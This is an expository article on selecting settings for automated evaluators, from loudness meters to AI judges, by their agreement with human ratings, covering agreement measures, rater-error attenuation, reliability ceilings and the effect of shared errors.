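# Choosing automated evaluator settings by their agreement with human judgements

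## Background on choosing an evaluator's settings by agreement with people

An automated evaluator is a program that assigns a score or verdict in place of a human rater. For example, a loudness meter turns an audio signal into a number that should track how loud people find the sound, and an image-quality formula gives a picture a score that should track how good people think it looks. For text, developers increasingly use an AI judge, a language model that they prompt or train to grade the outputs of AI systems. An evaluator's settings are anything about it that the user can choose, such as a filter, a weight, a threshold, the wording of a prompt, or the model that does the grading. A configuration is one complete combination of settings.

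The usual way to choose an evaluator's settings is to try several configurations on items that people have already rated and keep the one whose scores agree best with those ratings. Acoustic engineers worked along these lines decades before anyone graded text with a language model. Kumagai, Suzuki and Sone (1984), in *A study on the time constant for an impulse sound level meter*, investigated which time constant makes a meter's readings reflect the loudness of impact sounds as listeners hear it. For generated text, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, say it is widely accepted practice to treat a higher correlation with human labels as a sign of a more effective evaluator. A human label is one person's rating or verdict, or a combination of several people's.

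People could do all the scoring themselves, but they are slow and cost money. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people each rated 300 short answers, so it took 2,700 ratings to cover the output of one very small model. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) puts the running cost of its AI judges at under half a dollar per thousand comparisons. So a team pays for human labels once, on a sample, and uses the program to score everything after that.

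The other reason is that there is often nothing except human judgement to check an evaluator against. Loudness is a sensation, so no instrument can measure it directly. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for broadcasting, says in its loudness standard that a meter reading is an estimate of subjective loudness, with an uncertainty that depends partly on the listeners. The helpfulness of a written answer can't be measured directly either. When a better reference exists, such as the known answer to a sum or a set of tests that a program must pass, an evaluator's user can check against that instead.

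### The procedure

1. Collect human labels for a sample of outputs. For sound and pictures the label is often a mean opinion score, the average rating of a panel, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. For text it may be a single person's "pass" or "answer A is better".
2. Run every candidate configuration on the same items, with the human labels hidden from it.
3. Compute the agreement between each configuration's scores and the labels.
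4. Keep the configuration with the highest agreement.
5. Check the winner on held-out labels, which are human labels that played no part in the choice.

People often skip the last step, which matters more as the number of candidates grows. The top scorer among many is partly lucky because its settings happened to suit the items in the sample, so its agreement on those items overstates its agreement on new ones. Salinas and colleagues searched 4,480 configurations, made their choice using 3,548 labelled comparisons, and kept another 3,000 for the final test.

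A loudness meter is a simple example of the procedure. Its time constant sets how quickly the needle follows the signal, and can be set separately for rising and falling levels. For ITU's *Short-term loudness metering* (2008), the Australian Broadcasting Corporation ran the meter with various rise and fall times on 49 recordings whose loudness 41 listeners had judged, then correlated the readings with the judgements. With the standard frequency filter, a rise time of 0.1 seconds and a fall time of 0.5 seconds gave the highest correlation, 0.9735. Equal rise and fall times gave 0.9677. The report called the effect weak and recommended equal times anyway, because those readings are easier to reconcile with the long-term loudness meter.

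The steps are the same when the items are written answers instead of recordings and a language model replaces the meter. Salinas and colleagues varied the grading model, its temperature (a number that controls how random its word choices are), whether it is shown each pair of answers in both orders, and the prompt, among other settings. One version of the prompt has the judge name the better answer by letter, another has it give each answer a mark out of ten, and either can require an explanation first. Rewording the prompt, like changing the meter's time constant, changes the scores even though the items are the same.

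Sometimes the grading model is the only setting to choose. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to decide whether compressed language models had answered financial questions correctly. They compared a model from DeepSeek with one from Anthropic on the same 3,000 responses, and the two agreed on 91.6% of them. One of the researchers then labelled all 252 responses on which the judges differed, plus 252 on which they agreed, without seeing either verdict. Labelling every disagreement was efficient because a response on which both judges give the same verdict cannot show which of them is closer to the human. When the two groups were weighted by how common they were, DeepSeek's model matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts and Anthropic's on 90.0%. With these 504 labels as support, the team used DeepSeek's model to score each compressed model's answers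 to 4,137 free-form questions.

### Measures of agreement

"Agreement" can mean several calculations, and the settings that score best on one may not score best on another. Below, xᵢ is the evaluator's score for item i, yᵢ is the human label, and n is the number of items.

The simplest measure is the match rate:

match rate = (number of items where xᵢ = yᵢ) / n

Percent agreement suits verdicts in categories that occur about equally often, such as "A is better" and "B is better". It is misleading when one category dominates. If people passed 90 of 100 answers, a judge that always outputs "pass" would match them 90% of the time without distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

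Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the matches that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the match rate, and pₑ is the expected match rate if each rater assigned verdicts at random while keeping the same overall frequencies. pₑ is calculated by multiplying the two raters' frequencies for each category and adding the products. For the always-pass judge, that is 1.0 × 0.9 for "pass" plus 0 × 0.1 for "fail", or 0.9. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means fewer matches than expected by chance. The measure suits categories of uneven size.

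Kappa does not fully correct for uneven categories, though. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that screened 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained safety violations. Judge A caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses, while Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B has both the higher match rate, 0.90 against 0.85, and the higher kappa, 0.42 against 0.38. A program that never flagged anything would have a higher match rate than either judge, 0.92. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, which averages the share of violations caught and the share of harmless responses let through. Judge A scores higher on that measure, 0.81 against 0.75.

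Their argument starts from the judge's purpose, which is to compare how often different models misbehave. If x is a model's true violation rate, TPR the share of violations the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags, the judge will report a rate of TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x). A true difference of Δx between two models therefore appears as (TPR − FPR)·Δx. Judge A shrinks a ten-point difference to about six points and Judge B to about five, so A gives the stronger signal. The algebra is right, but it assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades and that the reference labels are the truth. When the labels are opinions, the conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption. Elangovan and colleagues raise a separate problem with kappa and related measures, which correct for chance by modelling human guessing, whereas machines tend to make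 the same mistake every time.

For scores on a scale, researchers mostly use correlations. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points fit a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It suits continuous scores whose distances mean something, such as decibels. One extreme item can dominate it. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) repeats a warning from earlier work on translation that a single very good or very bad system can inflate r by any amount.

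Spearman's coefficient, ρ, is Pearson's formula applied to ranks instead of scores, with tied items each given the average of their positions. It suits ratings like "poor, fair, good", where the order is meaningful but the distances between ratings may not be. It also suits relationships in which one score consistently rises with the other, but along a curve rather than a straight line.

Kendall's coefficient works on pairs of items. Count the pairs that the evaluator and the people put in the same order (c) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (d). Without ties,

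τ = (c − d) / (c + d)

With ties, the usual version is τ_b = (c − d) / √[(c + d + e)(c + d + f)], where e counts the pairs tied only in the evaluator's scores and f those tied only in the human labels. *Kendallknight*, which describes software for computing the coefficient, recommends it for ordered categories and for data with outliers. It is also easy to interpret for a short ranking. With nine systems there are 36 pairs, and a τ of 0.89 means that 34 are in the human order and two are reversed. Both rank measures become harder to trust when ties are common, as they usually are when single answers are scored on a short scale. Elangovan and colleagues point out that if 100 items are rated from 1 to 5, at least 20 must share a rating.

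The choice of measure can change which configuration agrees best with people. For example, people might score five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale, while configuration A scores them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 and configuration B scores them 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4.

| Measure | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 0% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.14 | 0.50 |
| Pearson's r | 1.00 | 0.90 |
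| Spearman's ρ | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Kendall's τ | 1.00 | 0.80 |

B scores much higher than A on match rate and kappa, but A is perfect on any measure of correlation. If answers must reach a fixed pass mark, A's unadjusted scores will pass answers that people would fail. If the scores are only used to rank the answers, A makes no mistakes. A is probably the better choice in either case, because anyone who notices its constant gap can subtract two points, whereas no such adjustment would fix B's reversed pair.

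Real instruments show the same pattern. In the 2008 loudness tests, the midpoint reading of an older studio instrument, the peak programme meter, correlated with listeners' judgements about as well as the standard loudness algorithm did (0.9672 and 0.9677), but their average readings were almost 9 decibels apart. The ITU cautions that correlation gives no information about absolute offset. AI judges can fail in the same way. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those 36 also passed a test that compared their kappa with the kappa between human raters. A user who knows how the scores will be used can choose the measure of agreement before looking at any results, and probably should, since otherwise the measure becomes one more thing that can be chosen for the results it gives.

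### Single outputs and whole systems

Every measure above can apply at two levels. Item-level agreement compares the evaluator with people on single outputs, or on single pairs of outputs. System-level correlation first averages each system's scores over all its outputs and then compares the averages. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out both for the case where m systems each respond to the same n prompts. Let Xᵢ be the evaluator's m scores on prompt i, Yᵢ the human scores on the same prompt, and C any correlation:

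item-level = (1/n) Σᵢ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

system-level = C(X̄, Ȳ)

where X̄ and Ȳ list each system's average over the n prompts. Other researchers compute the item-level figure in one go over all items, as a single match rate or kappa.

An evaluator can agree closely with people about whole systems but much less about single outputs. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites translation trials of BLEU, a formula that scores a machine translation by its overlap with a human one. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 for whole systems and below 0.5 for single segments. Averaging explains most of this difference. If an evaluator's errors affect all systems alike, they largely cancel over hundreds of outputs, so the ranking of the systems still holds. Errors that favour one system do not cancel, however many outputs are averaged.

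In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured both levels for five current AI judges. They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous systems and vote for the better one. Each judge saw each pair of answers twice, once in each order.

| Judge | Item-level kappa | System-level τ (nine systems) | Same result in both orders |
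|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 85.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 89.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 78.5% |

A judge with a kappa of only 0.27 still put 34 of 36 pairs of systems in the voters' order, because its errors cancelled out when averaged. Such cancelling can't be relied on, since Han and Kim predicted before the study that the median τ would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. Averaging also doesn't remove a consistent bias, and GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did.

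System-level correlation is a noisy basis for choosing a configuration, even when the aim is to rank systems, because there are never many systems to compare. Salinas and colleagues compared it with item-level agreement, using 6,500 judgements for each. Item-level agreement separated a 72-billion-parameter judge from a 32-billion one, at 0.50 and 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.006. Spearman correlation over 26 systems did not separate them, at 0.88 and 0.90 with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.05. They therefore tuned on item-level agreement. This was reasonable, because the two measures mostly ranked their judges in the same order, and the two rankings also agree for Han and Kim's five judges. However, the choice relies on the judge's errors not favouring particular systems.

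### Reliability, validity and the assumption behind the method

Reliability means a measurement comes out the same when repeated. For a set of ratings, it is formally defined as the share of their variation that comes from the items rather than from rater error. Validity means the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

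The distinction matters for AI judges because repeatability is so easy to check, requiring only a second run and no human labels. Tiwari ran two small open-weight judges three times each on the 300 answers. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers. Its correlation with the average of the nine human raters was only 0.275, and it scored answers 23 points too high on average on a scale from 0 to 100. Noise in the human labels probably doesn't explain the low correlation, since the raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967. The other judge, Qwen2.5-7B, repeated its scores slightly less often and agreed with people slightly better. Both judges are small, and all the answers came from a single weak model, so the low correlations are poor evidence about stronger judges, but the gap between repeating a score and getting it right should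 carry over. Han and Kim's results show a milder version of this gap. Claude Opus 5.5 was the steadiest of the five judges when the order of the answers changed, but had the second-lowest agreement with voters.

Agreement with people is a better guide to validity than repeatability is, but it is still a proxy. Choosing by agreement assumes that the configuration closest to the raters is also the most valid, which would follow if the labels were exactly what the evaluator should measure. However, labels contain errors, so the expected correlation with them is below 1 even for an error-free evaluator. Random errors make the comparison between configurations noisier. Biases that the raters share, such as a preference for long or confident answers, are worse because a configuration with the same bias agrees with them more by making the same mistakes.

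Two judges can agree with people almost equally often and still give quite different scores. The two that Ye and colleagues compared differed by only 1.4 points in their agreement with the human labels, but re-scoring everything with the rejected judge raised the compressed models' accuracies by four to fifteen points. The judges erred in opposite directions. The chosen one tended to reject answers that the human accepted, and the other tended to accept answers that the human rejected. The statistically significant comparisons stayed significant and in the same direction, which was what the study needed, but the scores would have been much less useful to someone who wanted to know one model's actual accuracy.

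Someone choosing a judge by agreement from Han and Kim's table would pick Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Claude Haiku 4.5, both low-cost models, over the larger Claude Opus 5.5. Han and Kim read this as a sign that the cheaper models' preferences are closer to those of Arena voters, but they do not conclude that these models' verdicts are more correct. Opus may be worse at the task, or it may have detected errors that voters missed. Han and Kim cannot determine which is true because their data has only one vote per comparison and no other standard of correctness.

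## Theory of how rater error limits measured agreement

Even a judge that made no errors would disagree with Arena voters when the voters erred. The more often voters err, the lower that judge's agreement with them would be, and the less Claude Opus 5.5's low agreement counts against the model.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman published the basic mathematics of how measurement error weakens correlations. Earlier studies had failed to find correlations between laboratory tests and ratings of intelligence, and Spearman blamed much of this on poor measurement. He split each observed score into a true score and an error, which let him estimate what a correlation would have been without the errors (Revelle, 2014, *Charles Spearman*).

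### The attenuation formula

Suppose the evaluator gives item i the score Xᵢ = Uᵢ + dᵢ, where U is the stable part of the evaluator's score and d is random variation. The human label is Yᵢ = Tᵢ + eᵢ, where T is the item's true score, meaning the average it would get from an unlimited number of raters of the same kind, and e is the error of the raters who happened to label it. The errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores and to each other.

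In the covariance of X and Y, every term that contains an error is zero, so only Cov(U, T) remains. The errors do add to the variances, however: σ_Y² = σ_T² + σ_e², and likewise for X. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

r(X, Y) = Cov(U, T) / (σ_X σ_Y) = r(U, T) · (σ_U/σ_X) · (σ_T/σ_Y) = r(U, T) · √(ρ_X ρ_Y)

where ρ_X = σ_U²/σ_X² and ρ_Y = σ_T²/σ_Y² are the two reliabilities. The observed correlation is therefore the true correlation times the square root of the product of the reliabilities. Statisticians call the shrinkage attenuation.

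Labelling more items does not remove the limit that rater error puts on measured agreement, as Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* pointed out. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) give an example from psychology in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*. They simulated 200 people doing two reaction-time tasks, with a realistic amount of noise in each trial. The true correlation between the tasks was 0.78, but the observed one was 0.33. Testing more people would only have made the estimate of 0.33 more precise, whereas giving each person more trials would have raised it. For an evaluator, the items correspond to the people and the ratings of each item correspond to the trials.

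An error-free evaluator has r(U, T) = 1 and ρ_X = 1, so its expected correlation with the labels is

r_max = √ρ_Y

A rater's reliability limits how strongly an evaluator's scores can correlate with that rater's labels. If a single rater's reliability is 0.40, even an evaluator that gave every item its true score would correlate only 0.63 with the labels.

Noise in an evaluator's scores lowers the highest correlation it can be expected to reach with human ratings. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity Judgments* (2026) trained ten variants of each image-rating model and used the average correlation between their predictions as the model's reliability. It then used √(human reliability × model reliability) as the highest correlation to expect. For an AI judge that repeats its scores almost exactly, as Tiwari's LLaMA-3-8B did, model reliability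 is close to 1. Making such a judge more repeatable would barely raise its agreement with people, which is low because r(U, T) is low.

### Averaging several raters

The usual way to raise the ceiling is to pay for more ratings of each item. If k raters make independent errors of the same size, averaging their ratings leaves the true-score variance alone and divides the error variance by k. Writing ρ₁ for the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average is

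ρ_k = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_e²/k) = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. With ρ₁ = 0.40 and three raters, it gives 1.2/1.8 = 0.67, and the ceiling is √0.67 = 0.82.

The table below applies it to other panel sizes. It also shows how well one more rater from the same pool would correlate with the panel's average, and what an evaluator with a true correlation of 0.735 would score.

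| Raters averaged | Reliability | Ceiling | One further rater | Evaluator (true correlation 0.735) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The evaluator is the same in every row, but its measured correlation with people runs from 0.46 to 0.71. Correlations from studies with different numbers of raters therefore can't be compared directly. Comparing configurations on the same labels is safer, because the same factor multiplies all their true correlations and should leave their order unchanged. However, it also shrinks the differences between them. True correlations of 0.70 and 0.75 become 0.44 and 0.47 with one rater, and chance can easily reverse a difference that small when there are few labels.

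The first few extra raters help most. *A standard for test reliability in group research* (2012) notes that raising reliability beyond 0.80 has only a limited effect on results. Here, it takes six raters to reach a reliability of 0.80, which gives a ceiling of 0.89, and fourteen to raise the ceiling to 0.95.

All of this needs an estimate of ρ₁, which requires at least two ratings for some items. One method is to split each item's raters at random into two halves, correlate the half-averages across items, and use Spearman–Brown with k = 2 to scale the correlation up to the full panel. Another is the intraclass correlation, which compares how much ratings vary between items with how much they vary within an item. *SCRIBE* (2026) used both on ratings of 323 items, and the resulting ceilings agreed to within 0.005. Neither method would work on Han and Kim's data, which have only one vote per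 item.

The reliability of a single rating can be much lower than 0.40. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tested a model's estimates of how safe places look in photographs, and the reliability of one rating was only 0.138. Averaging the ratings of each image raised the ceiling to 0.737. The model's observed correlation was 0.262, so rater error explains some of the low correlation but far from all of it. With one rating per image, the ceiling would have been about 0.37 and the expected correlation about 0.13, so the same model could have seemed useless.

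*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges against workers' ratings, reports a more extreme case. Ratings averaged by occupation had an estimated reliability of 0.093, which puts the ceiling on a judge's correlation with them at about 0.30. Ratings averaged by broader family of occupations had a reliability of 0.731 and a ceiling of about 0.85. Rater error is thus another reason why correlations tend to be higher for whole systems than for single outputs.

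Reliability also depends on the items. It is the share of variance in ratings that comes from true quality, so the same raters are less reliable on outputs of similar quality. If ρ₁ is 0.40 on a varied sample, halving the standard deviation of true quality while error variance stays the same cuts σ_T² to a quarter and lowers ρ₁ to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6) = 0.14. A ceiling estimated on a mixture of good and terrible answers is therefore too high for a comparison between good ones.

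The formulas treat every item as equally hard to rate, which is often wrong. For example, listeners may all give a badly distorted recording the lowest mark but disagree about a slightly muffled one. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a ceiling on agreement that allows rater noise to differ between items, and applies it to speech-quality ratings. One can check the ceiling by running the whole rating exercise twice, since the correlation between the two runs should equal the ceiling's square.

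### The ceiling and the human-like bar

An evaluator can agree with human labels more closely than two human raters agree with each other, so the agreement between raters, which people often use as the upper limit for an evaluator, is too low a limit. Both raters' errors reduce their agreement with each other. An evaluator's scores need not contain any rater error, and the label it has to match may be an average of several ratings, which contains less error than a single rating.

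Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, separates two standards. One is the ceiling √ρ_k. The other, the human-like bar, is the correlation that one additional rater would be expected to reach with the label. It follows from the attenuation formula with r(U, T) = 1, since the rater is trying to measure the same true score, and ρ_X = ρ₁:

r_human-like = √(ρ₁ρ_k)

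If two individual raters correlate at ρ₁ = 0.40, a typical rater should correlate with the mean of three others at √(0.40 × 0.67) = 0.52, where 0.67 is the reliability of that mean. An evaluator that correlates with the mean at 0.60 does better than a typical rater but is still well below the ceiling of 0.82. The correlation between two raters can't be the ceiling, because the evaluator's 0.60 is 50% higher.

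When one of the three raters is compared with the three-rater average, the correlation is inflated because the average contains that rater's own errors. Its expected value is √(ρ₁/ρ_k), or 0.77, instead of the 0.52 expected for an additional rater. An evaluator at 0.60 would then appear much worse than a human rater, even though it exceeds 0.52. A fair comparison correlates each rater with the average of the others.

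Uto's essay benchmarks use quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. It is approximately

κ ≈ r · 2σ_X σ_Y / (σ_X² + σ_Y² + (μ_X − μ_Y)²)

where μ_X and μ_Y are the average scores. The fraction equals 1 only when the evaluator's average and spread match those of the labels, so √ρ_k is approximately the ceiling for this kappa too. Uto checked this by simulating 1,000 essays marked from 0 to 10 by two raters. With a rater error of about two marks, a scorer that knew the true marks reached a kappa of 0.890, against a predicted ceiling of 0.901. Two simulated raters reached only 0.683 with each other.

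The gap is also large for real essays. The table gives average kappas for two public collections, each with two ratings per essay.

| Collection | Ceiling | Human-like bar | Two raters with each other | Standard scorer | Stronger scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP (eight essay tasks) | 0.926 | 0.805 | 0.754 | 0.752 | 0.817 |
| ELLIPSE (six traits of learners' English) | 0.816 | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.538 | 0.685 |

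The standard scorer, a fine-tuned older language model (BERT), beats human–human agreement on ELLIPSE but falls short of the human-like bar. Someone who took 0.501 as the limit would therefore wrongly conclude that it could not improve. The stronger scorers clear the bar on average in both collections, but their figures come from slightly different data set-ups, so the narrow margin on ASAP doesn't mean much.

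Both standards rely on estimates when there are only two ratings per essay. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used about 80 trained raters for each speech, enough to compare the formula with what individual raters did. Each speech was a 90-second recording of an English learner in a role-played conversation. The scorer combined measurements of pauses and speaking rate with a language model's mark for the transcript's fluency. Uehara did not fit the scorer to the human ratings.

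The 80-rater average for fluency had a reliability of 0.979, which implies 0.371 for a single rater. The ceiling on an evaluator's correlation with that average is therefore √0.979 = 0.99, and the human-like bar, the correlation expected of a single rater, is √(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60. Raters' measured correlations with the consensus averaged 0.62, close to the predicted 0.60, but the median was 0.73. A minority of weak raters pulled the average down, which the formula can't show because it assumes equal accuracy across raters.

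Uehara's scorer reached 0.818 on 130 speeches, above the raters' average and median and higher than 81% of the individual raters. The best rater reached 0.88, so the "single-human ceiling" in the title is an average that many raters exceed. An evaluator at 0.65 would also have beaten that average while doing worse than most of the raters. When there are enough ratings per person, the evaluator's rank among the raters is more informative than whether it beats their average.

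In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) apply the same two standards to ratings of how strongly people associate phrases such as "a chiseled jawline" with each gender. For women and non-binary people, the scores of the 16 language models they tested centred around or above the level of a typical rater. They caution that a model can exceed either standard by chance in a finite sample, so a result slightly above the ceiling need not mean anything is wrong.

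### Right-or-wrong verdicts

Many AI judges output a verdict instead of a score, and the corresponding algebra is simpler. Suppose each item has a correct verdict out of two, a human rater finds it with probability h, and a judge finds it with probability j. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = hj + (1 − h)(1 − j) = (1 − h) + (2h − 1)j

A perfect judge agrees with the rater only as often as the rater is right, so the ceiling on agreement is the rater's accuracy, h. For two judges with accuracies j₁ and j₂, the difference in agreement is (2h − 1)(j₁ − j₂). If raters are right 85% of the time, judges with accuracies of 95% and 90% agree with them on 81.5% and 78% of items. The five-point gap shrinks to 3.5 points, but the better judge still ranks first. At h = 0.65 the gap would be 1.5 points, and at h = 0.5 the labels would carry no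 information.

If the two verdicts are also equally common, Cohen's kappa is 2 × agreement − 1, which works out as

κ = (2h − 1)(2j − 1)

This is another form of the attenuation formula. If two raters each have accuracy h, their kappa with each other is (2h − 1)², and a perfect judge's kappa with either rater is the square root of that, 2h − 1. Raters who are right 85% of the time agree with each other on 74.5% of items, with a kappa of 0.49, while a perfect judge would reach 0.70. The highest kappa in Han and Kim's table was 0.30. If voters were right 75% of the time, a perfect judge would reach 0.50, but h cannot be estimated from the data.

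Researchers have used the same formula to adjust results. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model supplied the reference labels, and human labels matched them on 97.5% of 3,212 samples. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, an evaluator that matches the model's labels 90% of the time would match the human labels 0.975 × 0.90 + 0.025 × 0.10 = 88% of the time.

Ranking judges by their agreement with raters is sure to match ranking them by accuracy only if raters are equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers. Suppose half of a set of answers are correct, and raters pass 99% of the correct answers but catch only 60% of the wrong ones. Judge P passes 90% of the correct answers and catches 95% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 92.5%. Judge Q passes 98% and catches 80%, for an accuracy of 89%. P agrees with the raters 74.1% of the time and Q 76.5%, so the less accurate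 judge ranks higher even though all the errors are independent. Because raters miss 40% of the wrong answers, P's greater skill at catching them adds little to its measured agreement.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for this case. Let θ be the share of items that are truly correct, s and f the rates at which the judge passes correct and incorrect items, and s_H and f_H the same rates for the human. Then

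P(both pass) = s_H · sθ + f_H · f(1 − θ)

P(judge passes, human fails) = (1 − s_H) · sθ + (1 − f_H) · f(1 − θ)

If s_H and f_H are known and differ, these two equations can be solved for the two unknowns, sθ and f(1 − θ), and the judge's error rates follow from those. Finding s_H and f_H is difficult because it requires a set of items whose correct verdicts are known from a better source than the raters.

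### Errors that judges and raters share

Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions. An answer that is wrong but fluent may mislead both the rater and the judge. Let a be the probability that the judge is right when the rater is right, and c the probability that it repeats the rater's mistake when the rater is wrong. Then

accuracy = ha + (1 − h)(1 − c)

agreement = ha + (1 − h)c

For a given a, each rater mistake that the judge repeats lowers the judge's accuracy and raises its agreement with the raters by the same amount. The table compares four judges with raters who are right 85% of the time.

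| Judge | Right when the rater is right | Repeats the rater's mistakes | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Independent errors | 95% | 5% | 95% | 81.5% |
| Some shared errors | 95% | 50% | 88.25% | 88.25% |
| All mistakes shared | 95% | 100% | 80.75% | 95.75% |

Someone choosing by agreement would pick the judge that repeats half of the raters' mistakes over both the perfect judge and the independent one, even though it is almost seven points less accurate than the independent judge. The ranking by agreement in this table is almost the reverse of the ranking by accuracy, and collecting more items would only make the wrong choice more certain.

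Judges that share far fewer errors with the rater can also reverse the order. For any two error rates, agreement equals the independent-error formula plus twice the covariance between the judge's errors and the rater's. A judge with 90% accuracy and a correlation of 0.21 between its errors and the rater's agrees with the rater 78% + 4.5% = 82.5% of the time, which is more often than the 95%-accurate judge with independent errors.

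An error correlation of 0.21 is realistic for AI judges, since it is the average that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found among ten of them. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one model's answers served as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated more accurate models. Neither result measures how often AI judges repeat human mistakes, so it is less certain how much shared errors affect agreement with human labels. Some experiments investigate this by sorting items by how much people disagree about them.

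Averaging does not remove errors that the raters share. Suppose quality accounts for 0.40 of the variance in ratings, a shared preference for long answers for 0.20, and individual error for 0.40. The raters' estimated reliability is then 0.60, because the formula counts everything they have in common as true score. With a very large panel the estimated ceiling approaches 1, yet an evaluator that measures only quality can't exceed √(0.40/0.60) = 0.82. One that gives length the same weight as the raters do can reach 1. Uto makes the same point about essays, warning that shared rater biases can put the real ceiling below the calculated one.

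### Correcting for rater error

Spearman's formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by √(ρ_X ρ_Y). For example, an evaluator that correlates 0.60 with labels whose ceiling is 0.82 has a corrected correlation of 0.73. This correction is useful for judging how good the chosen configuration is, or for comparing results from panels of different sizes. It doesn't help in choosing between configurations scored on the same labels, because dividing every result by the same ceiling leaves their order unchanged.

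Researchers seldom make the correction, and Rouder and colleagues think this is because it is unstable. In a small simulation with a true correlation of 0.80 and realistic noise from reaction-time tasks, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and 10.1% of them exceeded 1, the maximum possible correlation. Those tasks are very noisy, and the correction used two estimated reliabilities. Only one is needed for an AI judge that repeats its scores, so the corrected value should be more stable, except when the labels are as noisy as those in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*. That paper reports an interval of 0.010 to 0.087 for the correlation between half-panels. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the two ends of the interval gives ceilings of 0.14 and 0.40. An observed correlation of 0.20 would be half the higher ceiling but well above the lower one.

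The usual confidence interval for a corrected correlation ignores this uncertainty. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, gives a standard error that includes it. When only the labels need correcting, it reduces to

SE² = s_r²/ρ_Y + r²s_ρ² / (4ρ_Y³)

where s_r and s_ρ are the standard errors of the observed correlation and the reliability. The second term grows quickly as reliability falls. If the reliability has a standard error of 0.10, that alone adds a standard error of about 0.055 to the corrected value of 0.73 when three raters label each item, and about 0.09 when one does. In one of Moss's simulations with less well-behaved data, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 52% to 82% of the time, depending on sample sizes. Moss's interval contained it 87% to 92% of the time.

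Better standard errors do not help when the judge shares the raters' mistakes. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the correction that assumes independent errors is

j = (agreement − (1 − h)) / (2h − 1)

The correction gives an accuracy of 104.6% for the judge that repeats half of the raters' mistakes, when the true figure is 88.25%. An accuracy above 100% is impossible, so the error is visible. The judge with an accuracy of 90% and an error correlation of 0.21 gets a corrected accuracy of 96.4%, which looks plausible. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples. For human labels, these are items whose correct verdict someone has established by a better method than asking more of the same raters.

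## Calibration experiments on loudness and image similarity

People can make some judgements by matching, which can avoid the errors that arise when they use a marking scale in different ways. A listener can adjust the volume until two sounds seem equally loud, and an observer can pick out images that look equally good. For sound, the answer is in decibels, the same unit as the meter reading. These matching experiments belong to psychophysics, the measurement of how sensation depends on a physical stimulus.

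### Frequency weightings taken from listeners

A standard result in psychophysics is Stevens' power law,

S = K · Iⁿ

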